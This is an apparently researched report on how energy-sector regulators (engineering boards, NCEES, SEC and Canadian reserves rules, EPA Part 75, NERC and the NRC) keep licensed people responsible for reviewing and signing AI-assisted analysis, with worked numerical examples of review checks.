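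The rule's requirement that the engineer be involved throughout the work may cause more trouble in practice. If an AI agent completes a whole study overnight, the engineer who opens it in the morning has had no part in developing it. She can avoid this by making the agent stop for her approval after it gathers the data and again after it chooses which cases to test. Moore (2025), in *Thoughts from the Chair*, recommends that engineers work with people who know AI software to develop review methods. That seems sensible, because few engineers can assess a neural network alone, but the specialist's advice doesn't replace the engineer's own knowledge of the work.

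Florida has given less detail. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the Florida board's executive director, writes that only a licensed PE in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work, and that AI can't replace that engineer's judgement. She applies the same principle to work that Florida firms send to overseas teams. She asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, but doesn't answer. The board's chair invited engineers to suggest standards for its rules.

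The boards' national council, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025 at a meeting attended by delegates from 67 of its 69 member boards (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). The statement requires engineers to check AI output independently before using it, and calls for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. It also urges boards to write their own guidelines. The statement doesn't bind engineers in any state by itself. Idaho's board sent it to licensees in January 2026 with a letter explaining that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule (Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, 2026).

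In *What is AI, and why does it scare us?*, Gilmore (2026), executive director of Mississippi's board, asks whether making the engineer responsible is enough and whether using AI without acknowledging it is ethical. The American Society of Civil Engineers argues in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI can't be held accountable. That is a good reason to hold the engineer accountable, but it doesn't help her find an error hidden inside a vendor's product. The National Society of Professional Engineers would hold people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would put some responsibility on those best able to correct the software, though it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model whose developers never intended it for engineering.

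### Forged seals and NCEES's work in 2026

The agenda for NCEES's August 2026 meeting, in *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), lists no motion on AI but describes a rise in complaints about forged seals. Contractors on freelance websites offer engineering work and put a real engineer's name and seal on that work without her knowledge. She often finds out only when a customer or a reviewing official contacts her.

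A committee proposed clearer definitions of a seal and a digital signature, but admitted that they would not stop seal fraud. If delegates approved the proposal, another committee would draft the wording, and each state decides whether to adopt the council's model law. The committee's chair also suggested replacing images of seals with digital authentication like that used in banking. NCEES's *2026 POLC Minutes* (2026) mention a new working group on fraudulent seals.

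For now, anyone who receives a sealed study from an unfamiliar firm should look up the engineer's licence on the state board's website and contact the engineer using the details listed there, not those in the report. The model rules already call for a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes the document, which is much better evidence than a picture of a seal.

NCEES has also begun preparing investigators for complaints about AI. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, writes that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She advises firms to use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling before using it for anything that needs a seal. These are her own views, but engineers who can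 answer her questions from their own records would be well prepared for an investigation.

### An AI-drafted grid-connection study

If a developer wants to connect an 80 MW solar farm to a substation in North Carolina and hires a consulting engineer to study whether the grid can handle it, the engineer must seal the study. The utility's own planners might do the same study without a seal, because North Carolina exempts utilities' internal engineering.

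Two lines join the substation to the rest of the grid, and each can carry 100 MW. Another solar farm already supplies 60 MW there. Customers near the substation use 50 MW on a hot summer afternoon and only 15 MW on a mild Sunday in spring. The consultant's AI system selects the cases and runs them through a conventional power-flow program, which calculates how electricity divides among the lines. It then drafts a report, concluding that the grid needs no upgrade because if one line failed, the other would carry 90 MW.

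The engineer can check this with simple arithmetic. Ignoring losses, the remaining line must carry whatever the two solar farms produce and local customers don't use:

80 + 60 − 50 = 90 MW on the summer afternoon

80 + 60 − 15 = 125 MW on the spring Sunday

The second figure is 25% above what the line can carry. The program calculated the summer case correctly, but the AI system tested the wrong day. Planners often study the hours of highest demand because that is when customers are most likely to lose power. For a solar farm exporting electricity, the worst hour is often a sunny one with little demand. An engineer who only checked the program's arithmetic would have put their seal on a false conclusion.

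The table applies North Carolina's guidelines to each part of the study.

| Part of the study | What she must know | What she should check | What she should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid data | Which lines and generators the data covers, and its date | Line ratings and the existing solar farm, against the utility's current records | The input files, their sources and who verified them |
| Cases | When exports are highest and which failures matter most | That the study includes low demand and the loss of either line | The list of cases, with her changes and reasons |
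| Calculations | How the power-flow program works and what it leaves out | The worst cases, by hand and by running the program without the AI system | Both sets of results and the program version |
| AI system | Which steps it performs, its known weaknesses and where it sends data | That it didn't change inputs or drop failed runs | Its version, instructions, action log and her assessment of it |
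| Report | What the developer and the utility need to decide | That every figure matches the results and supports the conclusion | The drafts, her corrections and the exact version she sealed |

Verifying the data may take the longest. A utility's grid model can contain thousands of lines and transformers, and the consultant can't inspect them all. She can check the equipment near the substation and ask the utility to confirm in writing that the rest of the model is current. The guidelines say that "a licensee" must have verified the data, which seems to allow another licensed engineer to do it. She remains responsible for relying on that work. Grid data is often confidential for security reasons, so she needs to know whether the AI system sends it to an outside company.

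A neural network might replace the power-flow program and screen 5,000 cases in seconds. The engineer should then run the 50 worst cases and a random sample of the others through the power-flow program. If the network's results differ from the program's by more than a small margin, she should use the program's results.

### Oil and gas reserves

An oil company's reserves are the quantities it expects to recover profitably from known fields, and investors value the company largely by them. Nobody can measure reserves directly, so engineers estimate them with models. A simple one assumes that a well's output falls at a constant proportional rate. If *q* is today's daily output, *q*ₑ the output at which the well stops being profitable, and *D* the annual rate of decline, the remaining reserves are:

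365 × (*q* − *q*ₑ) ÷ *D*

A well producing 200 barrels a day, with a limit of 10 barrels a day and an annual decline rate of 0.20, has about 347,000 barrels left. At a decline rate of 0.25, it has about 277,000, or 20% less. A machine-learning model might choose the rate by comparing the well with thousands of others, but somebody has to decide whether those wells are similar enough.

In Canada, the person who signs is generally independent of the company, though regulators have sometimes let large producers use their own staff. National Instrument 51-101 requires a listed oil and gas company to appoint a qualified reserves evaluator or auditor with suitable experience and membership in a recognised professional body. Each year the company files a report, signed by the evaluator, that gives an opinion on whether the reserves data follow the Canadian industry's evaluation handbook in all material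 respects. The evaluator must evaluate or audit at least 75% of the estimated future net revenue from proved and probable reserves, discounted at 10% a year, and review the rest. Two senior officers, including the chief executive, and two directors sign a separate report.

The United States relies on disclosure. Item 1202 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to describe its internal controls over reserves estimates and the qualifications of the technical person primarily responsible for overseeing them. The rule doesn't expressly require the company to name that person, who can be an employee and need not sign an opinion. If the company says that an outside firm prepared or audited the estimates, it must file that firm's report. The chief executive and chief financial officer still certify the annual report as a whole.

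An investor in a Canadian company can therefore usually read a specialist's signed opinion, while an investor in an American one may have only a paragraph about an unnamed engineer's degree and years of experience. The American rules are more specific about technology. A company may base proved reserves on a "reliable technology", which can include computational methods, but only if field tests have shown that it gives reasonably certain results consistently and repeatably in the same rock formation or a similar one. A neural network that performs well across Texas doesn't meet this standard in a new formation until someone has tested it there or shown that the formation is similar to those where it was tested. The company must also describe in general terms the technologies behind any material addition to its reserves.

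### When a model replaces an emissions instrument

Large American power stations must monitor their emissions continuously, usually with analysers that sample the gas in the chimney. A *predictive emissions monitoring system* instead estimates emissions from operating data. For a gas turbine, it might calculate nitrogen oxides from the fuel flow, air temperature, humidity and power output. Engineers train the model on data from a period when a temporary analyser was also running. Since the 1990s, companies have sold versions that use neural networks, so regulators have dealt with this kind of model for far longer than with generative AI.

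Under Subpart E of 40 CFR Part 75, the operator must obtain EPA's approval before it can use a model-based system instead of an instrument to monitor emissions. Approval depends on a direct comparison with a certified instrument or a standard test method. The operator collects paired hourly readings over 720 operating hours on the main fuel, about a month of continuous running, and applies three statistical tests.

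| Test | Calculation | Result needed | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (F-test) | Variance of the model's readings ÷ variance of the instrument's | No higher than the critical value at 95% confidence, about 1.13 for 720 pairs | Readings that jump around too much |
| Correlation | Pearson's *r* between the paired readings | At least 0.8 | Readings that don't rise and fall with actual emissions |
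| Bias (*t*-test) | Average of instrument reading minus model reading | No higher than the margin that chance could explain | Readings that are too low on average |

Suppose the instrument's readings have a standard deviation of 10 parts per million and the model's have 10.5. The variance ratio is 10.5² ÷ 10², or 1.10, so the model passes the first test. Its correlation with the instrument is 0.93, so it passes the second. But its readings average 0.6 parts per million lower than the instrument's. The differences between the paired readings have a standard deviation of 3.87, so the margin for chance is 1.96 × 3.87 ÷ √720, or about 0.28. The model is biased because 0.6 is larger than that margin. Part 75 usually corrects an instrument with a low bias by multiplying its later readings by a correction factor, which would be about 1.015 here if the model's average reading was 39.4.

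Passing only one or two of the tests would prove little. A model that reported the average emissions figure every hour would have no variance or bias, but it would fail the correlation test because it wouldn't follow changes in emissions. A model that always reported half the true figure could have perfect correlation and still understate pollution. Emissions in one hour also resemble those in the next, so 720 readings contain less information than 720 independent ones, and the rule provides for an adjustment for this.

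The operator must also show that the system can supply valid data for at least 95% of operating hours over a year. None of these tests proves that the model will work in conditions absent from the trial. If a burner wears out and none of the model's inputs reflects the damage, the model will keep estimating the emissions of an undamaged turbine. The operator therefore needs to keep checking the model against real measurements, and should expect to test it again after retraining it.

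A person still has to sign the application and later emissions reports. The owners and operators choose a *designated representative* to submit them on their behalf. She certifies under penalty of law that she has personally examined the submission and that, after asking the people primarily responsible for the information, she believes it is true, accurate and complete. She doesn't need an engineering licence and doesn't have to rerun the statistics, but she does have to ask about them. She should therefore find out whether the trial covered the turbine's full range of output and whether anyone has changed the model since.

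### The witness who swears to a utility's forecast

When an American utility asks its state regulator to approve higher prices or a new power station, its case often depends on a forecast of electricity demand. A witness *sponsors* the forecast by submitting it with written testimony, swearing that the testimony is true, and answering questions about the forecast. The forecast usually needs no engineer's seal, and the witness may be an economist or a manager in the planning department. She need not have built the model, but she must be able to defend it.

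Lawyers for consumer groups, large customers and the regulator's own staff can request the data and calculations behind the forecast and then cross-examine the witness. These parties have hired their own experts and want to find mistakes. The witness faces this questioning before the regulator decides, while most other signers in energy face it only after something has gone wrong.

Suppose a utility uses a machine-learning model to forecast that demand will grow by 4% a year because of new data centres. A lawyer asks the utility's witness how much of the growth comes from projects without a signed contract, and what happens to the forecast if half of them are never built. If she can only reply that the model took everything into account, the regulator may give the forecast little weight. She should have run the forecast without those projects beforehand. She also shouldn't swear to a language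 model's explanation of the forecast unless she has confirmed that it describes how the forecasting model works.

In California, a party that bases testimony on a computer model must, on request, provide the input data, the output, and enough documentation for an experienced professional to understand how one leads to the other. State law also gives the regulator and the other parties access to the model itself so they can verify it. A utility that uses a vendor's AI system should secure this disclosure and access in the contract, because a witness can't satisfy the rule with a model that the vendor refuses to open and may have replaced by the time of the hearing.

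## Human authority in grid control rooms and nuclear plants

Few rules for the power grid or nuclear plants require a person to approve each action, because there may not be time. An engineer may have weeks to study a report before sealing it, but a control-room operator may have only minutes to act on a model's advice, and some equipment must react in a fraction of a second. Most of the rules instead put qualified people in the control room with authority to intervene, and leave the fastest actions to automatic equipment that engineers have designed and tested beforehand.

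The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and these become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and the people who operate their reactors.

### Certified operators on shift

A *balancing authority* keeps electricity supply equal to demand, a *transmission operator* runs the lines and substations in its area, and a *reliability coordinator* oversees a wider region and can give orders to both. In most of Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator.

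NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, or PER-003-2, requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. A reliability coordinator's operators need the Reliability Operator certificate, which covers eight areas, including emergency operations and voltage control. Balancing authorities and transmission operators may also use people with narrower certificates.

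An uncertified person, such as a trainee, may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the work. The standard refers to "personnel" and doesn't mention AI agents. A company could probably let an agent do some of the work, but a certified person must still fill the position.

The certificate does not show that an operator approved a particular action. An investigator can identify who was responsible for the grid at a given time from the work schedule and the operator's certificate number and expiry date, which are among the records NERC accepts as evidence. Companies must keep these records for three years or since their last audit, whichever is longer. To find out what the operator decided, the investigator would also need the control-room logs and recordings.

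NERC once had a standard, PER-004-2, that required reliability coordinators to have operators on duty 24 hours a day. When NERC asked FERC to retire it, NERC argued that other standards already covered the requirement. Canadian provinces adopt their own versions of these standards. Alberta's version, *Operating Personnel Credentials* from the provincial grid operator, AESO, takes effect in July 2029.

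### Authority to act

Other standards give operators their authority. TOP-001 requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing *operating instructions*, and IRO-001 does the same for reliability coordinators. A company that receives an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

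NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by the operating personnel responsible for the grid in real time. Suppose a model at ERCOT predicts that a line near Calder's power station will overload in 20 minutes and recommends that Calder shut down a generating unit. Calder has no duty under these standards to follow the recommendation until an operator at ERCOT issues it as an instruction. If software sent the same message without an operator's involvement, it is doubtful that the message would be an operating instruction.

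Control room operators already depend on models to use this authority. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, the company, to ensure that current and potential grid conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. The assessment usually uses software that simulates the loss of each major line or generator. TOP-010 requires the company to have a way to show its control room operators how good that analysis is. A company that adds a neural network to the assessment should therefore decide how operators will know when its output is unreliable. A warning that conditions lie outside the network's training data would be more useful than an average accuracy figure.

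ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can make faster, better-informed decisions. Operators keep their authority, but if the company uses the time saved to give them more decisions, they may have less time to question each one.

### Automatic actions that nobody approves

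Much of the grid already runs without a person approving each action. When lightning strikes a line, protective relays detect the fault and disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. If the grid's frequency falls too far below its normal 60 hertz, other relays cut off blocks of customers to prevent a wider collapse. Control software adjusts the output of some generators every few seconds. About every five minutes, ERCOT's market software calculates new output levels for power stations and sends them electronically. ERCOT's rules generally require generators to follow them.

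People still decide how these systems act, but they do so in advance. An engineer chooses the frequency at which a relay will cut off customers, and a committee may spend months debating the rules for dispatching power stations. This works because the relay follows a fixed setting that another engineer can read and test. A neural-network relay might perform better on average, but engineers couldn't check it by reading a single setting.

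Another organisation formally reviews some automatic equipment. A *remedial action scheme* detects a particular problem on the grid and takes a planned action, such as shutting down a generator, to stop the problem from spreading. The definition excludes ordinary fault relays and most equipment that cuts off customers when grid frequency is low.

For example, suppose Calder's power station has three 250 MW units and two lines connect it to the grid, each able to carry 500 MW. If one line failed at full output, the other would have to carry 750 MW, 50% more than it can. A scheme that shuts down one unit almost immediately when a line fails lets the station produce the full 750 MW. Without the scheme, the station might have to stay at 500 MW, because an operator couldn't diagnose the problem and shut down a unit in time.

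### How a reliability coordinator reviews a scheme

FERC made NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), or PRC-012-2, binding through its *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). Under the standard, the owner of a new scheme must send the reliability coordinator information about what the scheme detects, what it does and which technical studies support it before putting it into service. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review the scheme unless the two agree on another schedule. If Calder sends the information to ERCOT on 10 January, ERCOT has until the end of May. Calder must resolve any reliability problem that ERCOT finds and obtain ERCOT's approval before using the scheme.

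The coordinator gives the approval as an organisation, and PRC-012-2 doesn't require a named person to sign it. Other companies may help the coordinator with the review, but it makes the decision alone. ERCOT is neither part of Calder nor a public authority, so Calder should file ERCOT's approval separately from internal sign-offs and regulator approvals.

The owner must go through the process again if it makes a functional change to the scheme, which includes any change to:

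- the grid conditions or failures that the scheme monitors
- the actions it takes
- its hardware, except for like-for-like replacement
- its logic, except to correct existing errors
- the amount of backup equipment

This is more precise than the European rules on trading algorithms, which leave "substantial update" undefined. It would also make frequent retraining impractical. If Calder used a machine-learning model to decide when to shut down a unit, retraining that changed when the model shut it down would probably count as a change to the scheme's logic. NERC doesn't mention retraining, but if so, a model retrained every week could need a review of up to four months each time. Calder would do better to freeze the model and submit a new version when it has a good reason.

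At least every five years, a planning coordinator, which studies the grid's future needs, must evaluate whether the scheme still solves the problem it was designed for and whether it interferes with other equipment. For most schemes, the coordinator must also check that the grid would stay stable if a single faulty component triggered the scheme by mistake. In Calder's case, that means studying what happens if a broken sensor shuts down 250 MW when both lines are working.

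The owner must take part in a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve if the scheme could not contribute to serious disruption, such as a cascading blackout, by failing or acting mistakenly. When the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to help analyse what happened. If anyone finds a deficiency, the owner generally has six months to submit a plan to correct it. A written approval from 2021 is weak evidence about the scheme today unless the file also contains the later tests and evaluations.

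### The named manager for cyber security

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards include a duty that resembles the British senior manager regime. CIP-003 requires a company to name one senior manager with overall authority and responsibility for meeting the CIP standards, and to record any change of manager within 30 days. The manager must approve the company's cyber-security policies at least every 15 months. She may delegate certain tasks, but the company must document who received each task and when. Unlike Britain's financial regulators, NERC doesn't vet the manager before she takes the job.

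She doesn't have to approve each AI system or its output. A separate standard, CIP-010, requires companies to authorise changes to the software on their more important control systems, so installing an AI tool there may need authorisation. That authorisation concerns security, so a tool could pass every security check and still give bad advice about which line to disconnect.

Reviewing an old approval requires knowing which version of the standard applied at the time. CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). FERC has also approved CIP-003-11. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* explains that this version adds password protections for remote users and requires companies to detect intrusions into lower-risk systems.

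### NERC's white paper and the work on data centres

In November 2024 a NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations recommended that operators have the final input on actions that AI generates. The paper isn't a standard, so NERC can't penalise a company merely for ignoring it.

A company that wants to follow the white paper should decide whether "final input" means that the operator approves each action or only that she can stop it. Suppose a system proposes twelve switching steps to restore power after a storm. The operator could approve the whole sequence, as long as the system stops if grid conditions differ from what it assumed. Asking her to confirm each step would give her more control, but by the tenth she might be confirming them out of habit.

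NERC's binding work related to AI has since focused on data centres as customers of the grid. Its May 2026 guideline on large loads was voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) notes, although NERC addressed it to data-centre developers and equipment makers as well as the companies it regulates. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that on 16 July FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", including AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. NERC submitted its proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

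These standards address data centres' effects on the grid and don't settle how operators should use AI. But they concern a problem that an operator's final input can't solve. NERC has observed data centres cutting their demand, or making it swing, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. Engineers have to prevent these sudden changes through equipment design and automatic controls.

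### What only a licensed reactor operator may do

Nuclear rules are more explicit about which actions only people may take. After an examination, the NRC licenses each reactor operator for a particular plant. A senior operator has a further licence to direct other operators.

Under NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.54, a plant may not let anyone without an operator's licence manipulate the reactor's controls, except supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is how readily the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Other equipment can affect power indirectly, such as when a change in the turbine's output changes how much heat it draws from the reactor. A plant may operate that equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

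While a reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room. A plant with one operating reactor generally needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift.

The regulation also lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. A senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. If an AI system recommended such a step, the senior operator would still have to approve it first, however little time there was.

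It is less clear whether an AI agent that moved the control rods would count as someone "manipulating" the controls. The rule refers to people, and some reactors already adjust their rods with conventional automatic systems that the NRC has reviewed as part of the plant's design. To use an AI agent this way, a plant's owner would have to justify the design to the NRC. Having a licensed operator watch a screen would not make an unapproved system acceptable.

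### Automatic shutdown

An emergency reactor shutdown does not require human approval. The NRC's design criteria require a reactor to have a protection system that starts automatically when measurements such as pressure, temperature or power pass set limits. In most American reactors, the system drops or drives the control rods into the core within seconds. An operator can also start a shutdown by hand.

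The engineering standard that the NRC applies to these systems requires a protective action to continue to completion once it starts, and requires a deliberate step by an operator to return the system to normal. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the danger of interrupting such an action. Emergency pumps started automatically to keep the core covered with water, but the operators, who had the authority to intervene, misread the situation because of misleading instrument readings. They reduced the flow, and part of the core melted.

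In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Bye, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argues that emergency shutdown systems don't seem ready for AI. Engineers traditionally make these systems reliable through diverse equipment, analogue backups and mathematical proofs, and the industry has been wary even of ordinary digital systems. Bye draws a contrast between AI developers who are content with 94% accuracy and nuclear process control, where the acceptable failure rate is around one in a million.

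He is more open to AI elsewhere in the plant. A machine-learning controller that keeps a tank's water at the right level could be acceptable if engineers limited its inputs and outputs, tested it for that job, and had a separate safety system in case it failed. The plant's safety would then depend on the separate system. These conditions are hard to meet when AI software connects to many other systems, because a tester may not find every connection.

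Bye also distinguishes AI tools by who uses their output. He sees no regulatory concern when engineers use a language model to search thousands of old incident reports, because they have time to check what it finds. If the plant connects the same model to the control room to advise operators, the model becomes part of the process that controls the reactor and needs much closer scrutiny. A plant should review an AI tool again when its users change, even if the software has not.

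### Independent checks on nuclear design analysis

Most analysis of a nuclear plant takes place long before it operates. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires plants to verify designs that affect safety, for example through a design review, a simpler or alternative calculation, or testing. Someone other than the designers must check the design, though they may work for the same organisation. Design changes need similar checks and, generally, approval from the organisation responsible for the original design.

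This rule may be the best safeguard against a bad AI-drafted calculation, but it doesn't require the checker to use different software. Suppose a cooling system must remove 30 MW of heat after an accident. An engineer asks an AI system to work out how hot the water will get if it enters at 30°C. With two pumps moving 1,200 kilograms of water a second, the water warms by about 6°C:

30,000 kW ÷ (1,200 × 4.18) ≈ 6°C

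The result, 36°C, is below the design limit of 40°C. But nuclear safety analysis generally has to assume that one component fails. With only one pump, the flow halves and the water warms by 12°C, to 42°C. If a second engineer asks the same AI system to check the work, its analysis may again rely on both pumps. The plant would have met the requirement that a different person check the work, but the check would have had little value. Before using the system, the second engineer should work out for herself which equipment the analysis may assume is working.

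Under 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant must also get a licence amendment from the NRC before it departs from a calculation method that its safety report describes and on which its design or safety analysis depends. Replacing such a method with a neural network would usually be a departure unless the NRC had already approved the new method for that purpose.

### The NRC's search for gaps in its rules

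In 2023 the NRC began studying whether its rules would suit AI. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report from that year, found that the rules didn't explicitly address AI or autonomous control, and that nuclear plants were using AI only for work that wasn't safety-related.

The Southwest Research Institute carried out the study for the NRC, which published it in October 2024 as document ML24290A059. According to the NRC, the study covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the researchers started with the guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations, then used the potential gaps they found to look for conflicts in the regulations. They asked whether AI could be used for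 the work a guide covers, and whether the guide is flexible enough to allow that use and gives enough help to evaluate it.

They identified 71 guides with potential gaps, or at most about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that an operator or technician performs a task that AI could perform |
| Special computations | Guides don't give enough help in judging calculations that use AI |
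| Testing before and during start-up | Lists of systems to test may leave out AI and its particular risks |
| Habitable control rooms | Guides protect the people inside, but a fully autonomous plant might only need to protect its equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this routine work; this category has the most guides |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides suit AI as well as other software, but may need additions |
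| Radiation safety | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals, and companies may want AI to help with them |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn if AI runs some controls, or how they would take over |

Most of the NRC's requirements specify what must be done but not that a human must do it. The rules on licensed operators are among the exceptions. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis calls the regulations "fairly flexible".

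The regulations also leave the method of calculation open, with two main exceptions. Models of the emergency core cooling system, which keeps the fuel from overheating after a pipe breaks, must be based on physics and have certain features. So must models of *fracture toughness*, which estimate how well the steel of the reactor vessel resists cracking after years of radiation. A neural network that had learned to predict either result from data alone wouldn't meet these requirements, even if its predictions were accurate. Serious cooling failures are also rare, so past data would be a poor basis for predicting how one would unfold.

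A plant shouldn't treat the main finding as permission to replace people. If a regulation requires a monthly pump test without specifying who performs it, the plant's licence or its own procedures may still assign the test to a technician. The researchers compared AI with the wording of the rules and didn't test whether any AI system could do the work safely. An applicant can use the 71 guides to predict which parts of its case the NRC is likely to question.

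### What the NRC has done since

The study recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and how to test and document AI calculations. It also suggested that the NRC learn from other agencies and run a pilot programme. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that companies asked for regulatory sandboxes, where they and the NRC could examine safety-related uses of AI together.

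An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the group preferred guidance, such as an internal handbook for NRC staff or a single regulatory guide on AI. New binding rules and leaving everything unchanged were among its four least preferred options. Preferring guidance is reasonable because it is quicker to revise as AI changes. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and NRC reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

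More than a year later, the NRC's page on AI still described the 2024 study as a foundation for future work on guidance. The page, last updated on 5 November 2026, now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in most places where an earlier version had "artificial intelligence". The description is otherwise almost the same. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the NRC applies its term even to ordinary tools such as software that sorts incident reports. It may help to search for the agency's requirements under both terms.

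### An international exercise on AI monitoring

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has tried something close to the sandbox that American companies wanted. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the first exercise of the agency's International Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab. Regulators, plant operators and technology specialists wrote a mock safety and security case for an AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data, then examined the case over two workshops.

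The participants thought such a system could detect problems earlier and reduce costs, but they found it hard to justify technically. They suggested independent checks on its data and tight limits to keep it from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. For using AI to justify running a plant closer to its safety limits, they insisted on several independent barriers, such as a physics model or fixed rules that could confirm the AI system's result before the plant relied on it.

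They also concluded that explainability isn't enough for uses with serious safety consequences. An operator may receive a clear explanation for an alarm and still have no way to tell whether it is true. Bye asks whether the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires is possible without insight. The operator could compare the AI system's output with a second source of information, such as an instrument that the system doesn't use.

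RegLab was a discussion of a hypothetical case, so it provides informed opinion about what regulators might accept but no evidence of how well such a system would perform. The participants also raised, but didn't settle, the legal question of whether a regulator that could watch the plant's data live would share responsibility for a problem it saw and did nothing about.

### Operators under Part 53

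Part 53, the NRC's licensing framework designed for advanced reactors, would change the human role more than any of the agency's work on AI. Some of these reactors rely on natural forces, such as gravity and the circulation of hot water, to stay safe without human help. Under the NRC's October 2024 proposal, a plant could use *generally licensed reactor operators* if its owner showed that it needed no human action to meet its safety criteria. The owner would train and test these operators under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC wouldn't examine and license each one.

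These operators would still have to monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they worked. The proposal also replaced the fixed number of operators per shift with a staffing plan that each applicant would have to justify. A developer could argue for fewer people because automation does more of the work, but the developer would need to analyse what the remaining people do and whether they can do it.

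Existing plants need a licensed operator's knowledge and consent before other equipment changes the reactor's power. The proposal would also let a reactor follow changes in electricity demand automatically if an operator, an automated control system or a protection system could immediately refuse a demand that threatened safe operation. Software could therefore make a decision that now requires a licensed operator.

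An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations extensively by November 2026. Before deciding how many licensed staff they need, developers should therefore check the current text of Part 53, and companies running existing plants should check the current text of section 50.54.

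## How to review model output before signing it

The rules for brokers, banks, engineers and grid operators usually specify who must sign an analysis, but seldom how to review it. A principal's signature on an advertisement can look the same whether she studied the advertisement for an hour or glanced at it. Signers therefore need their own review method, and anyone who later judges an approval needs evidence that the signer followed that method.

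A sound review has seven steps: identify the intended use and model version, check the inputs, form an independent estimate, test the sensitive assumptions, examine unusual cases, record disagreements, and then approve, limit or refuse. The independent estimate comes early because it is harder for a reviewer to form her own after seeing the model's answer.

### One forecast from first check to signature

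Suppose Calder's fuel manager must sign a model's forecast of how much gas the Texas power station will burn in January. Traders will buy the gas as soon as she signs.

The reviewer begins by writing down what the forecast is for and which version of the model produced it. A forecast that is good enough for next year's budget may be too rough for buying gas. The version matters because the approval doesn't cover a later run.

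Next she checks the inputs that most affect the result against their original sources, such as the weather service's forecast rather than the copy in the model's report. She looks for wrong dates, wrong units and missing data. If someone enters a gas price per therm where the model expects a price per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the price will be a tenth of what it should be.

A reviewer who reads a long list of inputs still needs to check the important ones. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested how well consumers could spot errors in automated credit decisions. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* reports that listing the data made wrong inputs harder to spot, although it helped people challenge flawed logic. Consumers aren't trained reviewers, so this is only weak evidence of how a professional would handle the same list.

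Before opening the forecast, the fuel manager works out a rough answer herself. One of the station's three 250 MW units will be out of service for maintenance all month. Each megawatt-hour takes about 10 MMBtu of gas, and January has 744 hours. Even if the other two units ran at full output all month, the station would burn only:

500 MW × 744 hours × 10 MMBtu per MWh = 3.72 million MMBtu

She then opens the forecast, which is 3.9 million, more than the station can burn. The model's data wrongly listed all three units as available, and she missed this because she had checked the weather and prices but not the maintenance schedule.

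If she had read the forecast first, 3.9 million might have seemed reasonable for a cold month. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, reports that people rely less on a wrong AI recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a PSAM 18 conference paper on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) recommends deciding first for conclusions that matter to safety. Because of the effort involved, he doesn't recommend it for every AI output, but a rough upper limit like the fuel manager's takes only a few minutes to work out.

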